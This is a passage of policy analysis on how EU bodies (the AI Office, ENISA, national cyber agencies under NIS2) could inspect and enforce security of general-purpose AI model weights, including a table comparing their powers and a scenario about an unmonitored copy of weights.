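The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and must entrust the work to the AI Office. The July amendments promise the office "adequate resources", and their preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But they don't specify how many staff, or mention people who know how to attack networks.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue a formal alert, which may lead to an evaluation. Badly protected weights could presumably justify an alert if the model were dangerous enough. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call for applications.

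ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a smaller role. It supports national authorities, organises exercises and drafts certification schemes, but doesn't spy or conduct attacks abroad. Under the AI Act it has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, a group of companies, civil society organisations and public bodies that advises the Commission. ENISA can therefore comment on how the AI Office approaches security, but the Act doesn't let it examine a lab.

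France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI know more about real intrusions because they help organisations that foreign states have attacked. Both are separate from their countries' foreign intelligence services, which might make them more acceptable to a developer's customers than the NSA or GCHQ. This separation also means they have less experience of breaking into systems themselves.

The main law that could let national authorities inspect a developer's network is NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity that covers cloud services and commercial data centres, among others. It lets them inspect the most important companies on site, order security audits and scan the companies' systems. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, but the definition is open to interpretation. Even if it did, the authorities would mainly check whether its service was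 secure and reliable, much like the inspectors under Britain's planned data-centre rules.

| | Evaluation of a model | Inspection of an AI system | Supervision under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | AI Office or appointed experts | AI Office, with national help | National authorities |
| What do they examine? | The model and what hosts it | For example, a developer's own chatbot | The company's networks and systems |
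| Can they enter buildings? | The Act doesn't provide for it | Yes, in the EU | Yes, generally in their own country |
| Can they demand the weights? | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Can they test the defences? | Perhaps from the inside, with access the developer provides | Remote inspections, but no explicit right to stage an attack | Audits and scans |

The Commission could draw on the cyber agencies' knowledge without changing the Act. It may appoint outside experts after a public call, and could favour testers whom ANSSI has approved for security audits. It must consider whether those experts have worked for any AI developer in the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the few firms that know how training clusters work. It is less certain that the Commission could use national officials, because the amendments expressly let the AI Office use investigators from member states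 when it examines AI systems, but the provisions on models mention only independent experts.

The EU's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI might give ENISA a more formal role. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum on the plan and on its enforcement work on 16 November. If the plan had ENISA define "adequate" in measurable levels, the AI Office would have a much better basis for finding that a company had failed to meet its duty. Testing defences against state attackers would still depend on the member states, which remain responsible for national security and may not want to share their best intelligence with the Commission.

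### Legal power or offensive skill?

Suppose a lab has an old, unencrypted copy of its weights on a storage system that nobody monitors. The AI Office could demand the lab's register of copies, and the lab would risk a large fine if it knowingly left the old copy out. But if the lab had forgotten the copy, it could honestly submit an incomplete register, and the office would probably not notice.

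The NSA might do better because it could learn from its spying that a foreign service had found the copy, or help the lab look for the copy in a joint exercise. But the lab could decline the help if it distrusted the NSA, or accept the help and still delay the repair.

The AI Office's lack of offensive experience matters less for finding basic faults. Most developers seem to be at around RAND's security level 2, and an official doesn't need to be a hacker to ask who can download the weights or when an outsider last tested the network. The possibility of a fine also makes the answers more reliable than those to an ordinary questionnaire. A developer that sells nothing to any government still has to answer, unless it stays out of the EU market.

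At SL4 and SL5, an official can learn much less from documents, and the office would need testers with recent knowledge of state attacks. Most such testers work for governments.

The AI Office may also face opposition from the US government, as Britain's AI Security Institute did, if its experts ask for engineers' logins to systems that hold the weights of American models. An American lab might then have to choose between a fine in Europe and trouble with its own government. Written questions avoid this conflict, which may be one reason the Commission started with them.

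Enforcement after a theft would be difficult too. The Commission would have to show that the protection had been inadequate, because a very capable attacker might defeat even adequate protection. Unless an intelligence agency shared what it knew about the attack, the AI Office would depend heavily on the developer's account of how the weights were stolen.
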